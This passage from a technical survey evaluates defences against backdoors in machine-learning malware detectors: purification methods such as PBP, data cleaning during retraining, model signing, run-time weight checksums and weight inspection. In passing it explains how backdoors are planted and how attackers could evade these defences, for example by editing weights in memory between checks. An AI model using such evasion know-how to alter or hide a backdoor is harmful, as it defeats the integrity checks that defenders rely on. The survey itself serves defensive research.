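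The last step uses the formula of masked retraining, the method Costales and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, but with a different mask:

new w = old w − η × m(w) × g(w)

PBP sets m(w) to −1 for the suspect weights and 1 for the rest, so a step that would normally reduce the error instead moves the suspect weights in the direction that increases it. Doing this in every round would damage the detector's normal performance, so PBP adds the reversed step only in every second round of normal fine-tuning.

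Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor intact because trusted files do not contain the trigger. In the simple detector that adds up weights, training changes only the weights of features present in a file, so the trigger's weight stays where the attacker set it. Similarly, a neuron that responded only to the trigger would have a gradient of zero on trusted files, so reversing the gradient step would not change it. PBP therefore probably depends on the noise and on backdoor neurons that also respond to ordinary files.

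Nguyen and colleagues prove that the weights converge if η is small enough. However, the proof covers a simplified version in which every weight reverses direction at every other step, and the weights can converge while the backdoor remains.

### Results for two kinds of backdoor

The researchers tested PBP on a broad backdoor in Windows detectors and a selective one in Android detectors. For Windows, they used the EMBER collection and the combined trigger that Severi and colleagues introduced in 2020. For Android, they used the *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack by Yang and colleagues, who had left defences against it to future work. Its trigger was meant to protect only Kuguo, the largest malware family in the Android collection. Both attacks changed feature values rather than working programs. The trusted files made up 10% of the training data.

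For comparison, the researchers tried ordinary fine-tuning and four variants of it. One retrains only the last layer. Two others start by replacing the last layer's weights with random ones; one then trains the whole network, and the other trains every layer except the last. The fourth, feature shift tuning (FST), pushes the last layer's weights away from their original values. The table shows the share of marked malware that passed and the clean accuracy before and after PBP.

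| Backdoor | Marked training files | No repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best of the four variants | PBP | Clean accuracy before | After PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, all malware | 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| Windows, all malware | 1% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 15.4% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Windows, all malware | 2% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 17.8% | 99.0% | 96.6% |
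| Windows, all malware | 5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 17.6% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Android, Kuguo | 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 70.4% | 3.8% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Android, Kuguo | 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 97.1% | 13.3% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Android, Kuguo | 2% | 99.5% | 100% | 0.01% | 4.7% | 98.6% | 96.6% |
| Android, Kuguo | 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

PBP was the only method that worked at every poisoning rate tested. Its published results for Windows at 0.5% and 2% are identical to two decimal places, which may be a copying error. On Android, FST did better than PBP when 2% of the training apps were marked, removing the backdoor almost completely while keeping clean accuracy at 98.6%. But FST hardly helped at 0.5% and 1%, and a defender does not know the poisoning rate. Attackers have good reason to keep the rate low. Yang and colleagues marked only 0.1% of the training apps in their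 main tests, a fifth of the lowest rate at which Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP.

The Android results also help show how much of the *Jigsaw Puzzle* attack's success came from poisoning and how much from the trigger itself, which the paper left open. In Nguyen and colleagues' reproduction, a clean detector missed only 0.01% of Kuguo apps carrying the trigger, so nearly all of the effect came from poisoning, at least for this family.

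The Windows results are harder to interpret. A clean EMBER detector already missed 70% of the marked malware, because the combined trigger consists of values that make a file look benign. (Elsewhere the paper gives this figure as almost 90%.) Removing only the backdoor should therefore have lowered the share of marked malware that passed to about 70%, but PBP lowered it to between 15% and 18%. The repaired detector had probably become more likely to classify files in general as malicious.

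### The cost in false alarms

Nguyen and colleagues confirm that PBP loses accuracy because it classifies some benign files as malware. Half of the EMBER test files are benign, so a drop of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy would mean false alarms on another 4.9% of benign files. The Android drop of 1.8 points corresponds to false alarms on about another 2% of benign apps. Both increases are far above the 0.1% false-alarm limit in many detection tasks.

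A defender could remove these false alarms by raising the threshold after the repair, but some marked malware would then pass again, and the paper does not report how much. It also does not compare PBP with lowering the poisoned detector's threshold until it raises as many false alarms as the repaired detector. That comparison would show how much of the improvement comes from changing the right neurons.

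On Android, 20 more rounds of ordinary fine-tuning on the same trusted apps recovered some of the lost accuracy. For the detector poisoned at 0.5%, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.2%, but the share of marked apps that passed also rose, from 3.8% to 5.7%. At the three higher poisoning rates, accuracy rose to about 97.5% and even fewer marked apps passed than before. The researchers report no such test on Windows.

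### How many trusted files are enough?

According to the paper's summary, PBP needs trusted files equal to only 1% of the training data, which for Android was 983 apps. That was enough to remove the backdoor but not to keep the detector useful. The table gives the range of results across the four poisoning rates.

| Trusted apps, as a share of the training data | Marked Kuguo apps that pass after PBP | Clean accuracy after PBP |
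|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% to 4.0% | 91.3% to 95.7% |
| 2% | 0.2% to 18.4% | 93.6% to 96.5% |
| 5% | 8.2% to 14.9% | 96.3% to 96.5% |
| 10% | 0.9% to 13.3% | 96.6% to 96.9% |

About 90% of the apps in this collection are benign, so a detector that called every app benign would be about 90% accurate. A repaired detector with 91.3% accuracy is of little use, even if it catches almost all the marked malware. If the errors added by the repair were all false alarms, the detector would wrongly flag about another 8% of the benign apps.

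The mix of trusted files also matters. When their malware came from only three families, every marked Kuguo app still passed after PBP. When it came from about 30 of the 323 families in the training data, fewer than 1% passed. With one malicious app for every hundred benign ones in the trusted set, 49% of marked apps passed, but four per hundred were enough for PBP to work. For EMBER, where half the training data was malicious, using a trusted set with one malicious file for every ten benign ones reduced clean accuracy to 83%.

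*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025), which is not about malware, concludes that repair methods in general still rely heavily on having enough trusted data. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* when they tried Selective Amnesia on a detector of botnet traffic. This method fine-tunes a network on random labels until it no longer performs its ordinary task or responds to the backdoor, then retrains it for the ordinary task on clean data. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, the method did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% did not stop it entirely. Clean data is also more expensive in security than in image recognition, because an expert has to analyse suspicious files, whereas almost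 anyone can check a label on a photograph.

PBP's settings are also hard to choose. Adding more noise removes more of the backdoor but also lowers the detector's accuracy. The backdoor survives if the defender treats only 0.1% of the weights as suspect, but treating 15% as suspect makes the detector worse at its normal task. Nguyen and colleagues could tell which settings worked best because they had the trigger. A defender without it can measure only the loss of accuracy and has to trust that the recommended settings suit their own detector.

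### Attacks that PBP has not faced

PBP worked on networks with 22 million to 120 million parameters and on a convolutional network, a type that scans its input for local patterns. There is much less evidence that it works across different attacks, because the malware tests covered two attacks and only one protected family, Kuguo. The Kuguo trigger was also not particularly selective, since it let 41% of other malware pass in Yang and colleagues' own features-only test.

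Nguyen and colleagues did not test PBP against an attacker who knows about it, and nobody seems to have published an attack designed to survive it. Such an attacker could try to spread the backdoor over many neurons that the detector also needs for ordinary files, so that reversing their training would damage the detector too much.

PBP may also be less suited to backdoors planted by editing a finished detector, though this too is untested. If an attacker changes ten weights in memory, as Costales and colleagues did, the statistics stored during training don't change and contain no trace of marked files, so the practice network would have less to imitate.

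### Older methods from image recognition

Three older defences come from research on images, where a typical trigger is a small patch that determines the classifier's output regardless of the rest of the picture. All three are less effective for malware detectors, which differ from image classifiers in relevant ways.

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean inputs, on the assumption that the backdoor occupies neurons the network otherwise hardly uses, and then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data. Xin and colleagues tried it against RAMP, their attack on networks that read a program's raw bytes. They removed 30% of the least active channels, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern. The share of malware carrying the trigger that evaded MalConv fell only from 95.4% to 88.6%, and for MalConvGCG from 21.9% to 14.9%. Clean accuracy hardly changed.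 Xin and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is not confined to a few dormant channels. This may be because triggers for malware detectors usually have to involve features that already influence the verdict.

Neural Cleanse reconstructs the trigger so that the defender can fine-tune the network to ignore it. Its search for the trigger failed against Yang and colleagues' selective triggers, partly because malware detectors have only two classes to compare.

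Finding a trigger may not be enough to remove the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a test in which researchers searched for alternative triggers for image classifiers, then retrained the classifiers to label images with those triggers correctly. On one standard image dataset, the triggers still worked more than 95% of the time for three kinds of backdoor. For a fourth kind, the success rate fell to about chance on that dataset but not on a second one. A backdoor can evidently respond to many different triggers, so suppressing one leaves the others working.

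STRIP leaves the network unchanged and checks each incoming file by mixing it with clean ones. It had already performed poorly against selective triggers on Android when Xin and colleagues adapted it to raw bytes by appending pieces of benign programs to each file. With the threshold set to wrongly reject 5% of clean files, the adapted version missed every file containing the trigger.

They also tested Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defence that picks out files it suspects are marked and trains the network to unlearn them. For MalConv, it found none of RAMP's 320 marked files, so the network unlearned clean files instead. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 56%, and 99.9% of marked malware still passed. For MalConvGCG, it found eight marked files and stopped the backdoor, but the detector was then right only half the time. These tests did not include PBP.

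### Cleaning up during retraining

Vendors retrain their detectors regularly, so they can also remove a backdoor by keeping the marked files out of the next version's training data. Severi and colleagues designed a way to do this without any trusted files. Their method examines the training data rather than the detector's neurons, so it works with decision trees as well as neural networks.

The method assumes that the marked files all carry a benign label, resemble each other in a few important features, and are a small minority. The vendor first picks the features that matter most to a simple decision tree, 16 out of about 2,300 for Windows programs, and sorts the files labeled benign into clusters by these features. It then trains a temporary detector on all the malware plus the largest cluster, which it assumes to be clean, and measures this detector's error on each remaining cluster.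 The vendor adds the 5% of clusters with the lowest error to the training set and repeats the process with a new temporary detector.

Files that carry the trigger should be among the last to join the training set, because the trigger uses important features in an unusual way and a detector that has not yet trained on these files tends to misclassify them. Severi and colleagues stopped once 80% of the clusters had joined. They then either discarded the remaining clusters or overwrote their files' most important features with values from the accepted files.

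They tested this on traffic from a botnet called Neris, with up to 5% of the training data poisoned. When they discarded the suspicious clusters, the attack succeeded in 0% to 6.5% of cases, the F1 score ranged from 86% to 97%, and the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.02% to 0.21%. With the overwriting method and a detector made of decision trees, the attack succeeded in up to 11% of cases, but the F1 score stayed between 91% and 95% and the false-alarm rate at or below 0.08%. That rate is far lower than the PBP results imply, although the two methods ran on different data. The defense missed more marked traffic when the trigger imitated ordinary traffic, but such triggers were also less effective.

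The same approach might catch Bi-Iocane's mislabelled files, since they are near-copies of one malicious program labelled benign, and a clean detector's output should not match that label. It might also discard unusual but genuine benign software, which a vendor most needs to reduce false alarms. A selective trigger made of less important features could escape the clustering.

*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) addresses how a vendor can choose files for the next update when its current detector already has a backdoor. The vendor wants to keep new software and exclude marked files, but both look unlike the old training data.

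Their test replaces some of a file's most important features with values from a randomly chosen file, many times over, and records the average malicious score s. The relative change after replacing M features is

change(M) = 100 × |s(M) − s(0)| / |s(0)|

Replacing enough features should break the trigger and reverse the verdict, so verdicts on marked files should change most. STRIP relies on the opposite expectation, that a trigger survives the mixing and keeps the verdict stable. The expectations differ because a patch in a photograph can survive when another picture is laid over it, but a trigger made of important features is unlikely to survive a test that overwrites those features.

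In one experiment on network traffic, the researchers kept all Gmail traffic out of the training data so that it would count as new. After 100 replacements, scores changed by about 225% for marked samples, 150% for Gmail and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. Across the eight poisoned detectors, the best cut-off was between about 140% and 160%. Gmail's average change is in that range, so a filter set there could reject a lot of new but harmless traffic. An earlier method, DUBIOUS, did worse. It detected 96% of marked samples, but its overall error rate was 32%, or 72% when the samples included Gmail traffic.

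On Android apps, marked samples again changed most and new malware second most, but Yudin and colleagues give no detection rate. They also took the replacement values for the noise from malicious samples in the network traffic experiment but from benign apps in the Android one, because all the new Android samples were malware. A vendor sorting unlabelled new files would not know which kind of noise to use.

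## Checking that a detector's parameters have not been altered

Repairing a backdoored detector usually lowers its accuracy, so a vendor or customer first needs to know whether anyone has altered it. A vendor might train a PDF detector like the one Costales and colleagues attacked, save the detector's 107,400 weights in a file, and send the file to customers, whose computers load it into memory. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages, and no single check covers them all.

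### From training to a signed file

When training ends, the vendor has no correct set of weights to compare the new ones with. If the training files were poisoned, a training program that runs correctly still produces poisoned weights. The vendor can filter its data, or use a robust aggregation rule in shared training, but neither proves that the weights are clean.

The vendor can at least check that the weights came from the intended training run. Long runs save their progress in checkpoints, which an insider can alter. On the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, a security specialist at OpenAI, says that interns have sabotaged other interns' training jobs by altering a checkpoint from which training later resumed.

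A cryptographic hash would reveal a change to the detector's parameters. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single weight produces a completely different number, and finding a second file with the same hash should be practically impossible.

A defender can also repeat the training. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of eight countries, suggests reproducible builds, in which someone else builds the same model from its components and compares the hashes. If the training software gives repeatable results, a mismatch would reveal an edit made after training. The comparison would not detect poisoned training data, because the data would produce the same weights both times.

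A hash on its own does not protect customers, since an attacker who can replace the model file may also be able to replace the published hash. The vendor therefore adds a digital signature, which it creates with a private key and which anyone can verify with the matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a current scheme for doing this:

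1. The vendor's software hashes every file that belongs to the model, such as the weights and the configuration.
2. It puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature separately from the model.
4. The customer's software verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The check fails if any hash does not match. One hash is enough for a model as small as the PDF detector. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, suggests hashing portions of each file separately for extremely large models.

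Anyone who steals the private key can sign altered models. OMS therefore also supports Sigstore, which issues short-lived certificates tied to the signer's identity, so the vendor has no long-lived key to protect. An attacker who takes over the signer's account could presumably still sign altered models.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the files between signing and verification, but it does not rule out earlier changes, as NCSC-NZ warns. *BadEngram* (2026) lists three cases that a signed manifest does not detect: a model that was already malicious when the vendor signed it, a compromised signing or build system, and changes in memory after verification.

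If the vendor signs only at publication, an insider can edit the weights beforehand and the edited file will still get a valid signature. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and considers a second signature at publication worthwhile. If the two signatures cover different weights, the vendor has to explain the difference.

After an attack, a vendor can also use signed records of the data and process that produced each version of its detector. Once it has found poisoned files, it can look up every version trained on them, though the records don't reveal which files are poisoned. OpenSSF plans to combine such records with the model's signature in a single file in the second version of OMS.

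Signing has spread faster than verification. NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, uses the OMS software to sign and verify uploads. But in July 2026, Maruseac still described automatic verification by PyTorch and similar frameworks as a future possibility. An antivirus vendor does not have to wait for this, because its own program loads the detector and can reject a file that fails the check.

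CoSAI advises customers to verify a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. The second check catches changes made to the file on the customer's disk. Neither check shows that the file is the latest version, so an attacker could deliver an old, correctly signed detector that misses newer malware unless the update program also compares version numbers.

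### Checks while the detector is running

All of these checks would miss the edit by Costales and colleagues, because it changes the weights only in memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the same problem for large models, where an attacker could change the weights after they are verified but before they are used. To catch such changes, the software has to keep checking the weights in memory while the detector runs.

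Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed a very small checksum for this purpose. They divide the weights, stored as whole numbers from −128 to 127, into groups and add up each group. From the sum M they keep two bits:

S_A = floor(M / 256) mod 2

S_B = floor(M / 128) mod 2

Suppose a group's sum is 300, which gives the bits 1 and 0. Flipping the most significant bit of one weight changes the sum by 128. If the sum rises to 428, the bits become 1 and 1, and the program raises an alarm. A secret key determines which weights the program adds and which it subtracts, so an attacker cannot easily choose changes that cancel out.

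On an image classifier, the method caught about 96% of flipped bits and added less than 1% to the running time. The attack had cut the classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%. After detecting the flips, the program set every weight in the affected groups to zero, which raised accuracy to between 61% and 66%.

Li and colleagues designed the checksum for attacks that ruin a model by flipping its most important bits. A backdoor may need only small changes, which the checksum can miss. If an attacker raises two weights in the example by 20 each, the sum becomes 340 and the two bits stay the same.

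Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, used a hash that reacts to changes of any size. It processes a layer's weights byte by byte:

h_new = T(h_old XOR x)

Here x is the next byte, XOR combines two bytes bit by bit, and T is a table that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. The result is a single byte for the whole layer. Changing one byte always changes the result. If an attacker changes several bytes, the result has a 1 in 256 chance of staying the same.

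The researchers attacked six image classifiers 50 times each. Hashing one to five layers was enough to detect every attack, with no false alarms. The hashes and tables used at most 1.3 kilobytes, and on a small graphics processor the check took less than 1% of the time needed to classify one image.

To save time, Javaheripi and Koushanfar hash only the layers where a change would reduce accuracy most. This could miss a backdoor, since an attacker may prefer to change weights that have little effect on ordinary results, as Zeng and colleagues did with language models. The PDF detector is small enough to hash all four layers, which would take 1,028 bytes of storage, and the ten-weight edit would then escape detection with a probability of about 0.4%. An ordinary computer could also run SHA-256 over all the weights in a few milliseconds, which would make that probability negligible.

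The check also has to run often. Li and colleagues point out that attackers can get around periodic checking by changing the weights between checks. If a mail server checked its detector once an hour, an intruder could edit the weights, send the malware and restore the original values before the next check.

Hardware can check the weights each time the processor loads them. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret key to hide check bits in the least important bits of the weights. In the chip design, the circuit detected every single-bit flip, took up 0.41% of the chip's area, used 0.63% of its dynamic power and caused no delay. A version that also corrects errors restored an image classifier's accuracy from 10.1% to 94.9% after an attack flipped 500 bits. Like HASHTAG, this version concentrates on the layers most sensitive to errors. The researchers tested it on image and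 language models, not on malware detectors.

### Keeping the check out of the attacker's reach

These detection rates depend on the attacker being unable to interfere with the check. Li and colleagues assume that the core of the operating system is intact, and Javaheripi and Koushanfar keep the correct hashes in on-chip memory that the attacker cannot reach. The attacker that Costales and colleagues describe has administrator rights and could probably switch off a checking program or give it new hashes that match the edited weights.

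Protected execution uses the processor to isolate a program's memory from the rest of the computer. Intel's version, TDX, isolates a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), even from the administrator of the physical computer. A mail server could pass attachments to a detector in such a virtual machine. An intruder who controlled the mail server could then ignore the detector's verdicts but could not edit its weights. The protection would not help if the intruder broke into the virtual machine itself, for example through a flaw in the software that reads PDF files.

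Isolation and hashing can work together. *SILK* (2026) presents a system for language models that checks the weights as they arrive from untrusted memory and withholds the output until the check is complete. A malware detector could similarly release a file only after checking the weights that produced the verdict.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A customer who suspects that the vendor's original detector is already poisoned cannot check their copy by comparing it with that original. Some researchers therefore look for signs of a backdoor in the weights.

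Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, examine only the last layer of a neural network, which has one row of weights for each class. A backdoor that sends every marked input to one class teaches that class to respond to features from all the others, so its weights should be unusually high on average. The researchers calculate the average weight of each row, sort the averages from lowest to highest, and compute

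Q = (highest − second highest) / (highest − lowest)

If the averages are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.09, Q is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75, which suggests that the fourth class is the target of a backdoor.

Fields and colleagues tested this method on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers. When the trigger was a coloured shape, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Triggers that changed the whole image were harder to detect. The paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% at 9% false alarms, but its table gives 16.3%. The method also failed on an age classifier, where the target class had started with unusually low weights.

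Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, retested the method on a more varied set of image classifiers. It found only 58% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 16% of the clean ones. Their own method, HTell, tests how the last part of the network, called the head, responds to random numbers. For each class i, it averages the probability p that the head assigns to that class over N random inputs:

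r(i) = (1/N) × sum of p(n, i) over all inputs n

A backdoor tends to enlarge the range of values that lead to its target class, so the model assigns random inputs to that class more often. HTell flags the model if the largest r(i) exceeds a threshold. For some networks, it uses a related measure that gives more weight to high probabilities.

In a test on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean image classifiers, HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. It also detected 39 of 40 backdoors planted by flipping bits. However, Yu and colleagues first needed 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to set the thresholds.

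Neither group tested its method on a malware detector, and both methods would have problems on one. With only two classes, the second-highest average is also the lowest, so Q is always 1, whether or not the detector has a backdoor. HTell's two averages always add up to 1, and a clean detector might favour one verdict on random numbers for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Neither method applies directly to detectors built from decision trees, which have no final layer of weights.

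Checks on the last layer can also miss edits made elsewhere in the network. The ten-weight edit left the PDF detector's last layer untouched, so it would not change Q. It would not change HTell's result either if the tester treated the last layer as the head. Yu and colleagues found that when attackers kept the head fixed while planting a backdoor, HTell caught only 5% to 11% of the backdoored models. Testing one block earlier in the network raised this to about 90%.

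Programs designed to check malware detectors provide better evidence. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, run for a US research programme on backdoors, supplied 120 PDF malware detectors, half of them with a backdoor, for developing and testing such programs. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the 120 programs from ten teams that met the minimum standard had an average AUC of 0.948 in this PDF round. They did worse when the trigger was larger. A later round used Android malware detectors. The PDF result shows that backdoors in small malware detectors can leave recognisable traces, at least when the teams can practise on examples of similar attacks.

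### Comparing detection rates family by family

Vendors and customers can also test the detector's behaviour. NCSC-NZ recommends testing a model's performance before use and periodically afterwards, and keeping a registry of approved versions. A malware detector's vendor should compare each new version's accuracy with the previous version's on each malware family separately, because missing a rare family barely changes overall accuracy, as the downloader example showed.

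Suppose that a test set has 200,000 files, of which 40 belong to one family. The old version classifies 98% of all files correctly and catches 38 of the 40. The new version catches only two of them and gives the same verdict as before on everything else. The change in overall accuracy is the family's share of the test set multiplied by the change in its detection rate:

(40 / 200,000) × (5% − 95%) = −0.018 percentage points

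Overall accuracy drops from 98% to 97.982%, a change of 0.018 percentage points. Testing on a different 200,000 files would typically change the measured accuracy by more than that, about 0.03 points. The detection rate for the family alone drops from 95% to 5%, which a tester would notice.

Very small families are harder to monitor. If each of EMBER2024's 3,124 smallest families had exactly five files and a sound detector missed 5% of files at random, it would miss two or more files in about 70 of these families. The vendor would have to investigate all 70 or ignore drops of that size. If a family had 40 files, the same detector would have about a one in 50,000 chance of missing ten or more. A vendor should collect more samples of rare families before relying on this test.

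The test files also need trustworthy labels. NCSC-NZ notes that a comparison is invalid if the reference data are poisoned too. If a vendor takes its test and training files from the same public submissions, mislabelled malware could end up in both, and the test would count the detector's mistakes as correct answers. Shapira and colleagues found that even a clean test set will usually miss a backdoor unless some of its files contain the trigger.

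Customers rarely have enough labelled malware for such a test, but they could compare exact scores instead of verdicts. In the invented app detector, an app that sends texts, contacts the server and reads the phone's identifier scores 2.2. After the attacker lowers the weight for contacting the server, the app scores 1.7. The verdict is still "malicious", so only the score reveals the change. A vendor could publish the correct scores for a few hundred harmless files, and customers could run those files through the detector at random times. This check would miss changes to weights that don't affect any of the files' scores, and an attacker who could fake the scores would also avoid detection.

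### Which check catches which attack

The table covers only cases in which the attacker cannot disable the check or make it give a false result. "Weight inspection" means any method of searching a finished detector for backdoors.

| Route of attack | Signature check before loading | Run-time check of weights | Weight inspection | Per-family test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data or labels that hide a whole family | no | no | unlikely, because there is no trigger | yes, with enough correctly labelled samples |
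| Poisoned data that plant a backdoor | no | no | possibly | no, unless test files contain the trigger |
| Corrupted updates in shared training | no | no | possibly, if they plant a backdoor | yes for a missed family, no for a backdoor |
| Edit between training and publication | only if the vendor also signed the weights when training ended | no | possibly, if it plants a backdoor | yes for a missed family, no for a backdoor |
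| Edit to the file during delivery or on the customer's disk | yes | yes, if the reference hashes come from the vendor | possibly, if it plants a backdoor | only if someone tests the delivered copy, and not for a backdoor |
| Edit in memory | no | yes, if the check covers the edited weights and runs before each use | only if someone inspects the copy in memory | only if someone tests the running copy, and not for a backdoor |
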